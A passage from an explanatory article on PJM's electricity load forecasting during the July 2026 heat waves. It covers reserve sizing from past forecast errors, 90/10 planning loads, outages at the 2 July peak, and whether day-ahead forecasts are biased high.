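An operator can instead leave the central forecast alone and hold reserves based on past errors. In July 2026, for example, PJM's peak load exceeded the previous day's 6 p.m. forecast by more than 3% on four of the 31 days, and by at most 3.97%. A reserve of 4% of load would have covered the error on all 31 days. At a load of 160,000 MW, that is 1,600 MW more than a 3% reserve, which would have fallen short on those four days.

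Some of that reserve would not have to be ready the evening before, because PJM updates its forecasts during the day. But one month is a short record, and a reserve sized to that month's errors may not be enough under other conditions. The 4% reserve would have been far too small on 23 December 2022, when PJM's peak forecast was 6.6% below actual load.

For a whole season, planners use a one-in-ten load, often called the 90/10 forecast, which the summer's peak has a 90% chance of staying below. PJM (2026) forecast a typical summer 2026 peak of 156,400 MW and studied a 90/10 case of 169,100 MW. Hanson (2026) notes in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* that the estimated peak on 2 July came within 1,000 MW of the 90/10 figure.

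The typical forecast was 7% too low for the estimated July 2026 peak. It was also too low in 2025, when it was 154,000 MW and the summer's peak was 161,300 MW. A forecast with even odds of being too low each year will be too low two years in a row a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. But the planning load does need regular updating, because the estimated July 2026 peak exceeded even the high case for 2025, which was 166,600 MW.

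A grid can run short of power even when its planning load is correct. PJM had 180,200 MW of installed capacity for the summer, but 18,363 MW was out of service at the peak on 2 July. Before counting trade with neighboring grids, that left about 161,800 MW, which was about 6,300 MW less than unrestricted load. Demand response reduced load by most of that difference. Planners therefore keep capacity well above the one-in-ten load. WDAD Radio (2026) gives the standard reserve as 18.6%, which would put the target at about 185,500 MW if the percentage applies to the typical peak.

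### Do operators usually forecast too high?

The evidence for this claim comes mainly from California, where the upward adjustments apply to forecasts an hour or less ahead. These adjustments don't show that day-ahead forecasts are too high, in California or elsewhere. PJM's July record gives the claim little support. Its peak forecast missed by more than 3% on seven days, and was too high on three of them and too low on four. PJM attributed the high forecasts to cooler weather than forecast and the low ones to hotter weather.

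Load forecasts for extreme weather can also be too high. Most operators' forecasts for the December 2022 storm were too low, but PJM overestimated load in the winter storm of January 2026, according to RTO Insider. This may be because operators had learned from the earlier storm, though a different error in the weather forecast could also explain it.

Picking a day such as 2 July because its load was high makes it more likely that the forecast was too low, a bias that picking days by their forecasts avoids. PJM forecast more than 160,000 MW for both 2 July and 15 July. Load was about 2,100 MW above the day-ahead forecast on the 2nd and about 5,500 MW below it on the 15th. On average, the two forecasts were too high by 1,700 MW, but smoke on the afternoon of the 15th accounts for all of that overestimate.

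Detecting a modest bias would take many more days. PJM's average peak error of 1.77% in July corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2% if the errors are normally distributed. Over five independent days, chance alone would typically move the average error by 1%, or 1,600 MW at a load of 160,000 MW. Halving that would take about 20 independent days. Days in the same heat wave provide less evidence because their errors can share a cause, such as the smoke on 15 and 16 July.

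The July heat waves show that smoke can make a forecast too high and that demand response can reverse the sign of an error, but they don't show how accurate PJM's neural networks would have been without dispatchers' adjustments. To find that out, PJM could compare both the original model forecast and the dispatchers' final forecast with unrestricted load on every day when either forecast was high.
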